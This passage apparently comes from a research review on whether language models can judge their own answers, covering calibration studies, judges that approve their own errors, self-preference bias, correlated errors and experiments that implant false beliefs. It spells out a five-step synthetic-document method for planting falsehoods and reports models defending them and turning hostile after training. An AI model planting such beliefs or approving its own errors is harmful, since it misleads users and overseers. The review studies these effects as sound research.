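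On TruthfulQA, Becker and Soatto report an AUROC of 0.85 with GPT-3.5 and 0.95 with GPT-4, while Phalod reports 0.67 with Qwen-7B. Accuracy doesn't explain the gap for GPT-3.5, which got 54 per cent of its default answers right, against Qwen-7B's 53 per cent. A likelier reason is that the earlier study's score uses answer probabilities from five rounds of reasoning, while Phalod's check uses a single verdict given without reasoning. Becker and Soatto's ablation supports this. With equal weights, and so without a judge, GPT-3.5 already reached 0.859, and the judge's weights lowered that slightly. The high figure for GPT-3.5 is therefore evidence that sampling explanations helps on such questions, but it doesn't show that a model can judge its own answers to them.

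Phalod did not include self-consistency. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares it with P(True) and stated confidence, using gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence, averaged over ten ratings, had the best risk-coverage curve. With 50 questions, the uncertainty on each correlation is about 0.14, so their order could easily change in a larger test.

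### Asking a reasoning model to find flaws

A true-or-false verdict without reasoning may understate what a judge can do. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2024 or early 2025 that reason at length before answering. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence. A new session of the same model then received the reasoning from the first session and stated its confidence in the answer, which it could not change.

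The researchers wrote three prompts for the second stage. The first was neutral and asked the model to think about the reasoning. The second was more critical and asked it to identify the flaws. The third also asked for the flaws, but left out the confidence from the first stage so that the model could not simply repeat it.

In one example, the model is asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. It answers 1961 with 75 per cent confidence, reasoning from roughly when the two men were active. When it has to look for flaws, it describes this answer as a guess from biography and lowers its confidence to 20 per cent. The correct year is 1969.

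Mei and colleagues ran the second stage with three models on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. StrategyQA questions need several unstated steps, and SimpleQA questions are short, factual and hard for language models. Averaged over the models, the neutral prompt slightly increased calibration error. Asking for flaws reduced it on every set, except that the third prompt slightly increased it on StrategyQA.

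The average combines opposite results. After the second stage, calibration improved for OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, most of all on SimpleQA, but got worse for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated of the models. The share of Claude's confidence ratings between 90 and 95 per cent nearly doubled.

A GPQA chemistry question about the products of two reactions shows the difference. Both o3-mini and Claude got it wrong. The two prompts that asked for flaws lowered o3-mini's confidence from 95 per cent to 75 and 80. Claude had inferred that the second product must keep "hexahydro" in its name, but the answer key gives a "tetrahydro" compound. Claude endorsed its inference in all three checks, and its confidence rose from 90 per cent to 95.

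The improvements for o3-mini and DeepSeek are hard to interpret because the study reports calibration error and not AUROC. Asking a model for flaws can lower its calibration error even if it finds none. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and always states a confidence of 0.9. Its calibration error is 0.5. If it states 0.6 every time after being asked for flaws, the error falls to 0.2, but its scores still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. All the models got fewer than 40 per cent of the SimpleQA questions right, so almost any reduction in confidence would have lowered the error there. On an easier set such as StrategyQA, the same reduction can make a model underconfident, which may be why the third prompt did slightly worse on it. The example about Johns and Serra suggests that the models sometimes find real weaknesses, but we would need AUROC from before and after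 the check to tell how often.

More reasoning in the first stage did not substitute for a check. Mei and colleagues looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. On these questions, calibration error rose with more reasoning, by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, calibration error equals average confidence, so the models had become more confident in their wrong answers.

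### Models released in 2026

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of the self-entailment score, or of stable-explanations confidence as a whole, on a model released that year. The available measurements are of stated confidence, one of the signals a self-check would have to outperform.

That signal is now quite good in some models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.103 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.117 for GPT-5 at its standard reasoning effort. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation, scored 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Accuracy also affects the Brier score, so these figures don't isolate how well each model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

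In a test closer to a self-check, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before solving a problem with the confidence they stated afterwards, with their own reasoning in view. The later rating was often better, and the paper suggests that it helps more with multi-step problems than with recalling facts. On trivia the two ratings differed little. On logic problems, however, Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The lower AUROC means that, after working through the problems, the model was worse at telling which ones it had got right, not just more confident overall. The model gave the later rating straight after its solution, without a separate step to look for mistakes, so a dedicated judge might do better or worse.

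## Whether a model accepts its own errors, and whether another judge does better

The false acceptance rate for a model's own wrong answers bears most directly on the objection, but most of the studies so far report AUROC or calibration error instead. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured this rate for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They also had every model judge the other models' wrong answers, so their results give some idea of what a different judge would change.

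### An audit of six models

The VeriMap audit covers six small open models, three of them built for medicine, and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered every question. A new session of the same model then received the image, the question and the proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

On average, the judges approved 71.0 per cent of the wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the share of wrong answers they approved was larger than the share of right answers they rejected. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, was about 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

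These two averages imply that the judges approved about 81 per cent of right answers. An approval therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 0.81 / 0.71, or 1.15, which raises a 50 per cent chance to 53 per cent. Okutomi's experiment with short factual questions suggested a very similar ratio, 1.17.

These judges tend to approve whatever answer the prompt contains, which is part of the problem. Jin and colleagues took 255 questions on which one model, Phi-4, had approved an answer and had also produced a different one, and asked it to judge each answer separately. It approved both in 73 per cent of cases. For 68 of the 255 questions, one answer was yes and the other was no, and Phi-4 approved both in 93 per cent of those. The objection doesn't predict this, because a judge that shared the generator's false belief would approve the false answer and reject its opposite.

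### Own errors compared with other models' errors

To test whether models are especially likely to approve their own errors, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had each model judge all of them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. The prompt didn't identify which model had written the answer.

Comparing approval rates directly could mislead in two ways. A lenient judge approves many errors, both its own and other models'. Some models also write errors that persuade every judge, so such a model would approve many of its own errors without any bias towards its own output.

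Jin and colleagues separated these effects with a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that predicts the log-odds of approval by adding up several terms:

log-odds of approval = leniency of the judge + persuasiveness of the generator + dataset + own-error term + adjustments for individual cases

Each judge has a separate own-error term, which applies only when the judge and the generator are the same model. It measures how much more readily the judge approves its own errors than expected from its leniency and the errors' persuasiveness. The adjustments, known as random effects, account for judges approving answers to some questions more readily than others, and for a particular judge being unusually lenient on a particular question.

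The own-error term converts to an odds ratio, where 1 would mean that authorship makes no difference.

| Judge | Share of its own wrong answers approved | Odds ratio for own errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 |
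| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 |

An odds ratio multiplies the odds of approval, not the approval rate. If a judge would approve 60 per cent of comparable errors by other models, its odds of approving one are 1.5. For the judge's own errors, a ratio of 2.32 raises the odds to 3.5, an approval rate of 78 per cent, and a ratio of 8.53 raises them to 12.8, a rate of 93 per cent.

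All six judges thus showed *own-error dependence*, meaning they were more likely to approve wrong answers if they had produced those answers themselves. The objection predicts this, because a false belief that leads a model to write an answer should also lead it to approve the answer. But Jin and colleagues say that their result doesn't identify the cause, and that shared blind spots and the style of the answers may both contribute.

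### Two remedies that did not suffice

Perhaps the judge doesn't make enough use of the image. To test this, Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset and, where possible, the same type of task, then asked for a new verdict. The judge still accepted 66.4 per cent of the wrong answers it had accepted before, and 70.4 per cent of the right ones. (Pooled counts in an appendix give 74.3 and 79.6 per cent.) If only its approvals of right answers had depended on the image, the swap would have removed mostly those. The image therefore affected verdicts on right and wrong answers to nearly the same extent. However, the most similar image may show the same disease, in which case the judge should keep its verdict.

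For one dataset, they could also show the judge where to look, using boxes its creators had drawn around the relevant region of each image. Marking the region lowered approval of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points and of right answers by 6.4. Cropping the image to the region lowered approval of right answers more than of wrong ones. Neither change reliably helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, though this test had only 194 cases.

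Seeing the proposed answer might also bias a judge, so Jin and colleagues hid it and had the model solve the problem again. When the original answer was known to be wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0 per cent of cases. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3 per cent of the new answers were correct.

Having a model solve the problem again was a worse check than asking for a verdict. Averaged over the five datasets, about 90 per cent of wrong answers passed this check, compared with about 73 per cent for the ordinary judge. A second attempt by the same model shows only whether it reaches the same answer, and these models usually repeated their errors.

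### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues then designed a procedure, MirageCheck, that uses the same model throughout but asks it narrower questions. It applies only to answers the judge has already approved. Suppose a model has said that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lung. (The example is invented.)

1. *Contrast.* A new session answers the question without seeing the first answer, and says that air has leaked around the lung. The model then receives both answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as whether the space beside the lung looks white or black.
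2. *Measure.* Another session receives the image and this question but neither answer. It reports that the space looks black, and the procedure fixes this observation so that nothing later can change it.
3. *Bind.* The model receives the observation and both answers in random order, without knowing which one it proposed originally. It chooses the answer that the observation supports. Black suggests air, so the procedure withdraws its approval of "fluid".

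The rival answer determines what to look for, and the verdict depends on what is observed. If the rival counted as a second vote, the check would again depend on whether the model agrees with itself.

MirageCheck lowered the false acceptance rate to about 40 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 45 per cent in another. The two figures should match, since both average the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. In the best alternative, the model describes what it sees before it learns the proposed answer, and this method approved about 59 per cent of wrong answers. The abstract reports that MirageCheck improved on it by 14.6 points, which fits the 45 per cent figure.

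MirageCheck also rejected more right answers than the ordinary judge did, approving 62 to 64 per cent of them. Its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.4 to 1.6, compared with 1.15 for the ordinary judge, so it raises an even chance of being right to about 60 per cent. That is a clear improvement, but approval is still weak evidence that an answer is right.

MirageCheck's gain doesn't come only from being stricter. On one dataset, it raised balanced accuracy from 56.4 to 64.2 per cent, but when Jin and colleagues instead withdrew the same number of approvals at random, accuracy fell to 55.3. They also compared MirageCheck, which makes about nine calls to the model per question, with nine repetitions of the ordinary check. MirageCheck did better, but this control is less convincing because the repetitions ran at a temperature of zero. Repeated verdicts hardly differ at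 that setting, so the extra calls could add little.

It is also unclear what MirageCheck does when the rival answer matches the original. Solving a problem again mostly produced the same or a compatible error, so about a fifth of wrong answers had a rival that conflicted with them. Yet MirageCheck withdrew 37 to 46 per cent of the false acceptances, so some withdrawals may not have come from comparing two conflicting answers.

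On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, balanced accuracy was 51.8 per cent with MirageCheck and 52.0 without it. MirageCheck did not improve the answers much either. When Jin and colleagues fed the ordinary judge's verdicts back to the generator for five rounds, accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 per cent. With MirageCheck it ended at 41.3, so the better verdicts prevented the drop but did not correct many errors.

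MirageCheck sends every call to the same model, yet rearranging the calls helped, so the false acceptance rate depends on how the procedure prompts the model as well as on what the model has learned. The objection's inference from "same weights" to "same error" therefore doesn't hold for every mistake. But MirageCheck's Measure step also takes new evidence from an image, a source outside the model that bears directly on the answer.

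### From medical images to text

A question about the cause of scurvy gives the model nothing to look at, but a text version of MirageCheck could still compare two answers, sea air and lack of vitamin C, and derive a neutral question from them, such as whether sailors who drank lemon juice stayed healthy on long voyages. The model would not see either answer, and might correctly recall that the sailors did stay healthy. This is similar to maieutic prompting, which tests an answer through related claims. But the model would be relying on its memory, and if it had learned a whole false theory of scurvy, it might give an answer that fits the theory.

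The procedure should carry over better to text questions that include their own evidence. For example, an answer about a contract can depend on one clause, which a model can read in a separate session without seeing the answer.

The 71 per cent rate should not be generalised. It comes from small models tested on a hard kind of question. On a sample of ordinary images, the same kind of judge accepted wrong answers at a rate 22 to 34 percentage points lower. The judges also gave yes-or-no verdicts on short answers rather than scoring explanations, and the audit doesn't analyse how confident they were.

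In text and code, however, there is evidence that whether a model accepts an error depends on whether the error is its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models as judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used requirements that a program can check, so the correct verdict was always known. Some were instructions such as "no commas", from the IFEval collection, and others were tests that code must pass, from LiveCodeBench.

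For each judge, the study took the share of the judge's own failures that it wrongly passed and divided it by the average share for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On the instructions, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. They varied far more on code, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.78, GPT-5 had 20.15 and the largest Qwen model had 0.83.

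GPT-5's ratio is less alarming given that 97 per cent of its verdicts on code were correct. A judge that accepted 10 per cent of its own wrong answers and 0.5 per cent of other models' would also have a ratio of 20. Still, the ratio suggests that a judge can be very accurate overall but much less reliable on its own mistakes, which are the ones a self-check has to catch.

### Favouring oneself, or not knowing the answer

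In both comparisons, a judge could approve its own errors more often than other models' errors simply because it doesn't know the right answers. Its own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include answers to questions it got right, which it has good reason to reject.

Each study only partly addresses this. Pombal and colleagues grouped the coding problems by how hard they were for all twelve judges, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group with enough data to compute it. But a problem that is hard for the twelve judges on average isn't necessarily one that GPT-5 failed. In the mixed-effects model of Jin and colleagues, the adjustment for each pair of question and judge accounts for some of the difference. It can't account for all of it, because the regression assumes that these adjustments are unrelated to whether the judge made the error.

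Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this problem. They studied *self-preference*, the tendency of a judge to choose its own answer when it compares two. They kept only the questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative, and recorded the probability that it voted for its own answer anyway. Then they replaced that answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and recorded the vote again. The difference is the preference that depends on authorship:

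excess = P(vote for own bad answer) − P(vote for another model's bad answer)

They applied this control to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. It removed 89.6 per cent of the self-preference those studies would have reported. The abstract describes this figure differently, but the detailed results fit this reading. In 44 per cent of the experiments, the remaining self-preference was zero or negative.

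The average hides a good deal of variation.

| Questions | Judge | Vote for own bad answer | Excess over another model's bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Maths | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 9.1 points |
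| TruthfulQA | Gemma-2-9B | 28.9% | 12.3 points |

Nearly all of the self-preference disappeared on maths. More of it remained on TruthfulQA and, with large models, on MMLU.

This result doesn't answer the objection to self-verification. On the MMLU questions, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answer 35.5 per cent of the time and for another model's wrong answer 35.2 per cent of the time. It showed no favouritism, but it still voted for wrong answers in about a third of cases. The objection holds if a judge approves errors because it lacks the knowledge to reject them, whoever wrote them. If anything, the study supports this, since it finds that most of the apparent narcissism comes from judging questions the model can't answer.

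Roytburg and colleagues also ran a check that addresses the objection more directly. They kept only replacement answers that reached the *same* wrong conclusion as the judge's own, so that only the reasoning differed. On maths, code and MMLU, the average excess across eleven judges was then almost exactly zero, although it was about 13 percentage points for Llama-3.3-70B and 12 for Qwen2.5-32B. So when the conclusion was the same, it made little difference for most judges whether the reasoning was their own.

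Jin and colleagues tried another way to separate own-error dependence from self-preference. If a judge merely favours its own answers, it should favour its right answers as much as its wrong ones. They drew 1,200 answers, half of them right, and had all six models judge each one again. The table shows how much more often each judge approved its own answers than other models', in percentage points.

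| Judge | Extra approval of own wrong answers | Extra approval of own right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 36.0 | 10.0 | +26.0 |
| Lingshu | 18.7 | 4.8 | +13.9 |
| HuatuoGPT | 18.1 | 8.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.0 | 13.1 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 |
| Phi-4 | 5.8 | 12.9 | −7.1 |

The average difference is 7.1 points (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 12.0), so general self-preference doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. But no judge's result was statistically significant after correction for six tests, and without Gemma-4 the average falls to 3.3 points. MedGemma, which had by far the highest odds ratio in the main audit, shows no difference here. The evidence that judges favour their own answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they favour their own errors in particular.

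A model that favours all of its own answers, right or wrong, also gives a worse confidence score. If its approval rate rises by the same amount for right and wrong answers, the ratio between the two rates moves closer to one, so each approval is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Style explains some of the preference. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference as the gap between how often a judge prefers its own answers and how often a panel of three other models prefers them. After another model rewrote both answers in one style, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Such rewriting would not remove a learned falsehood, because the claim stays the same.

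Studies disagree on whether larger models are fairer. Chen and colleagues found that they are, with the gap at 21.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Roytburg and colleagues found that larger models tend to keep more of their self-preference after the control. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality from 20 models and found that more capable models were often no less biased and sometimes more biased.

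Differences in measurement explain at least part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues average over all comparisons, including the many in which a strong model's answer is better. Suppose a model's answer is better in 90 of 100 comparisons, and the model picks its own answer in 84 of those 90 and in 6 of the other 10. It picks its own answer 90 times in total, which matches the number of times its answer is better, so the gap is zero even though it picked its own answer in 6 of the 10 comparisons where that answer was worse. A self-check has to detect bad answers, so the relevant figure is the 6 out of 10.

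### What a different judge changes

Why a model judges its own errors differently matters less to a developer who only wants to know whether to use another model as the judge. If the other model rejects an error because it happens to know the answer, the developer benefits whether or not self-preference is involved.

The last table allows a rough estimate of how much a different judge would help. On average, a judge approved its own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and its own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. In the main audit, judges approved 71 per cent of their own wrong answers and 81 per cent of their right ones. Subtracting the extra approval gives about 53 and 71 per cent for a different model acting as judge. An approval would then multiply the odds that an answer is right by 1.3 instead of 1.15. This combines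 two different samples, so it can only suggest the size of the gain, which is smaller than the gain from MirageCheck. Most of the false acceptances remain, because the other judges were also lenient and lacked the correct answers.

How much a different judge can help depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Errors are *correlated* when they coincide more often than they would if the models failed independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although nobody has publicly stated that the two are directly related. More accurate models also shared more of their errors,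 so a developer who chooses a stronger judge can expect it to make fewer errors, but a greater share of them to match the generator's.

The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong can be higher than the share of all errors that comparing their answers would miss, because the second model may get some of the questions right. Suppose a generator gets 100 questions wrong, and a second model gets 40 of them right and 60 wrong. If the second model gives the same wrong answer as the generator on 87 per cent of those 60, comparing their answers would miss about 52 of the 100 errors and expose the other 48.

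*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for both parts. It runs each model several times on GPQA questions and pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other to the same question. The score is the number of pairs in which both answers are wrong and identical, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. If each model answers once and the second model in the example also gets 20 questions wrong that the generator got right, the score is 52 / 120, or 0.43.

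*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong option. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The vote did worse because a shared misconception can win a majority. This also limits how much a panel of judges can help. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different model families, which reduced self-preference on the instructions but did not remove it.

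Forecasts show a similar pattern, though the evidence is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But even excellent forecasters would have somewhat correlated errors. If an event surprises everyone, all their forecasts are wrong in the same direction, even if none of them held a false belief.

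A second model can also give a graded score instead of a verdict. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes *cross-model perplexity*, which measures how unlikely the generator's answer is under another model. The second model processes the answer without generating any text, and the method records the probability it assigns to each token. Perplexity is one divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability, so a typical probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2 and a typical probability of 0.02 gives 50. A high value suggests an error, so a system can send the question to a stronger model.

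This is the log-likelihood that Becker and Soatto found nearly useless for sorting a model's own explanations, but computed by a different model. A well-informed second model would assign "sea air" a low probability as an answer to the scurvy question, but one that had learned the same falsehood would assign it a high probability, and the perplexity would be low. Computing the score requires no labelled answers, but a developer would still need some to find out how often two particular models share their errors.

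### Evidence from outside the models

Another way to break the dependence is to give the judge evidence that neither model produced. *Retrieval* searches a collection of documents and gives the judge the relevant passages. A separately trained entailment model can then test whether a passage (the premise) supports a claim (the hypothesis). For the explanation that salt winds cause scurvy, the premise would be a page from a medical reference book instead of the question alone.

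Training the entailment model separately doesn't by itself add facts about scurvy to the check. The facts come from the passage, and the entailment model only has to read it correctly. The check can still fail if the search finds nothing relevant or the passage repeats the falsehood.

Jin and colleagues excluded retrieval and outside judges from their audit because they wanted to study a model checking itself, but one of their smaller experiments shows how supplied evidence can affect a judge's accuracy. Five judges decided whether a box on a medical image lay to the left or right of the middle, or above or below it. They gave a correct verdict in 48 per cent of attempts without help, 57 per cent when given the coordinate that settles the question, and 44 per cent when given the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant.

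The evidence has to bear on the exact point in dispute, so a search that returns true but irrelevant passages may not help. The judge also has to use the evidence. Even when given the relevant coordinate, which was enough to settle the question, the judges failed to give a correct verdict in 43 per cent of attempts. Stronger models would presumably do better at such a simple comparison.

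## What happens when the model has learned something false

In the tests so far, most of the errors were ones the models made without being trained to make them. An answer key shows that such an answer is wrong, but not whether the model had learned a false claim or was only guessing. To study learned falsehoods, researchers deliberately teach a model a false claim and then test whether it rejects the claim. These experiments test the objection's central premise, that a falsehood that affects what the model writes as generator also affects what it accepts as judge.

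### How to implant a false belief

The main technique is *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a finished model further on texts that take a false claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues used it in *Believe It or Not* (2025) to teach a model that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
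2. Have a language model write a large and varied set of documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers.
3. Mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, which helps to keep the model from mentioning the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
4. Train the model to predict all this text, as in its original training. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of each sort.
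5. Question the model without showing it any of the documents.

They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims fell into four groups, ordered from easiest to hardest for the model to accept.

| Kind of false claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
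| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The trained models repeated the claim and also applied it in other tasks. The cake model used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimates of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance.

The supporting reasons in step 1 matter for any score based on explanations. In the earlier calculation with a network of beliefs, a falsehood persisted despite two conflicting facts once it had a supporting belief. Synthetic documents supply many such supports, which a model can use when it has to explain its false answer.

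### Whether the model rejects its implanted belief

Slocum and colleagues gave each model a text that agreed with its implanted claim and asked it to identify what was false in the text. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to self-verification. The models usually failed to find the falsehood, except when the claim was one of the least plausible.

This supports the objection more strongly than a neutral check would, because the prompt implied that the text contained an error. A model judging its own explanations gets no such hint, so it would presumably miss at least as many errors. However, the models were reading someone else's text, and they might find errors in their own explanations more or less easily.

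Direct pressure did not help much either. In one test, researchers instructed the model to answer from common sense and first principles because its recent training had included something false. The implanted beliefs weakened only slightly. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions that followed from the false claim over four turns. The models mostly kept their beliefs and often defended them with details from the implanted story.

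More reasoning also had almost no effect on the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and prompted it to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was. They varied the length of the reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. In one transcript, the reasoning includes the common advice of 350°F but still settles on 450°F. Models rarely reversed a belief they had stated early in their reasoning.

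Slocum and colleagues discarded any answer to the open questions that was ambiguous between the true claim and the false one. This omission matters for confidence scores because a model that had become unsure would often give ambiguous answers, and a good score should detect that uncertainty.

The result was different for the egregious claims. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when it had to criticise a text that stated it. Step 3 of the objection, that the judge probably approves whatever rests on a learned falsehood, therefore fails in this case. It fails because the law conflicts with a great deal of basic physics that the model had learned before.

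### Signs of disbelief inside the model

A model might treat a claim as true in its answers while its internal states still represent it as false. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for this mismatch in 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 synthetic documents about a different false fact.

Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and only the last layer's state determines the next word. The lens estimates how the state at an earlier layer would affect the output, and lists the tokens that state would make most likely. They placed a fact in a marked field of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and applied the lens at the end of the fact. At each layer they took the top ten tokens and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken",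 in English and Chinese. They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | that false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | false facts implanted in the other copies | 0.324 |

The last two figures are the average number of falsity words in each list of ten tokens, not the share of facts that the models flagged. A value of 0.324 means about one falsity word for every three lists.

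By this measure, a false fact that a model has been trained on looks just like a true fact in the original model, while the trained model still registers other false facts as false. The objection predicts this result, which may be related to Jin and colleagues' finding that judges' verdicts depend on the judges' own errors. The result also suggests that a second judge would help if it has not learned the same falsehood, since a copy of the model that has not learned it still shows signs of disbelief.

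But it is unclear how well a word count in the middle layers predicts the model's verdict. Sutradhar and Roger also trained two models to treat any fact in the marked field as something they already knew. They asked these models whether a false fact was accurate, then told them twice that it was wrong. The count separated the facts the model never held on to from the others with an AUROC of 0.79 in one model and 0.47, no better than chance, in the other.

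The training also seems to have made the models more likely to accept false claims in general. The count fell from 0.534 to 0.324 even for false facts they had not been trained on. In a separate test, Sutradhar and Roger asked whether things were real or fictional, including some they had invented, such as a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari.

| Model | Average probability of "real" for real things | Average probability of "real" for invented things |
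|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 |

Learning one false fact made the models much more willing to accept unrelated made-up claims. If the same happens when a model judges its own explanations, it would approve more errors in general, including errors unrelated to the implanted claim. A falsehood learned in ordinary training may not have this effect, in which case experiments with implanted facts could overstate how much a single learned falsehood harms a self-check.

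### Reciting a falsehood and absorbing it

A model that reliably asserts a false claim may *recite* it, stating it in answers while its internal states still favour the truth, or *absorb* it, also treating it as true when it reasons and judges. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that how a model learns a falsehood affects which of these happens.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and one at the worst level was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. After training, the models' answers to new questions were about as wrong as the answers they were trained on. Yet when the researchers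 listed the true answer with five wrong ones as lettered options and measured the probability of each letter, the models still gave the true answer the highest probability.

Stable-explanations confidence relies on the probabilities of the answer letters. A model that repeats falsehoods in free text might still choose the right letter on a multiple-choice question, so a multiple-choice test could miss the problem entirely. A judge that is given the true answer alongside the false one might catch an error that the generator makes in free text.

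The second experiment changed one fact at a time. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the original model clearly treated as true, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. For each fact, they prepared two sets of training answers, both based on the same false outcome.

- For the *instructed-false* set, the model that wrote the answers had instructions to answer incorrectly, on the basis of the false claim that Remain had won, and never to admit that the claim was false.
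- For the *immersive-false* set, its instructions described a world in which Remain had won, with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues deleted these instructions before training, so both sets consist of ordinary questions with answers that assert the falsehood. The sets differ only in how the answers are written. The researchers did not test synthetic document finetuning.

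To find out whether the true fact survived, they used a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state and scores how true a statement appears to the model. They computed

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. Suppose statements that Leave won score 1.2 on average, statements that Remain won score 0.4, and s is 0.5. The surviving belief is then 1.6. If training changes the two averages to 0.5 and 0.8, it falls to −0.6, and the false version now appears truer than the true one. (These numbers are invented.)

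Models trained on either set asserted the false outcome when answering new questions. But immersive training pushed the surviving belief below zero for most facts, while instructed training more often left the true version ahead. Testing the models only by asking them about the fact would not reveal this difference.

Training on false answers can lead a model to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, and this side effect is the study's main subject. For the instructed sets, models gave more such answers when they kept more of their belief in the true fact, with a correlation of 0.96 across the facts (apparently leaving out one outlier, about Pluto). Immersive training produced fewer harmful or hostile answers for 11 of the 12 facts. The probe's readings thus predict how the models behave on other topics, which is some reason to think that it measures something real.

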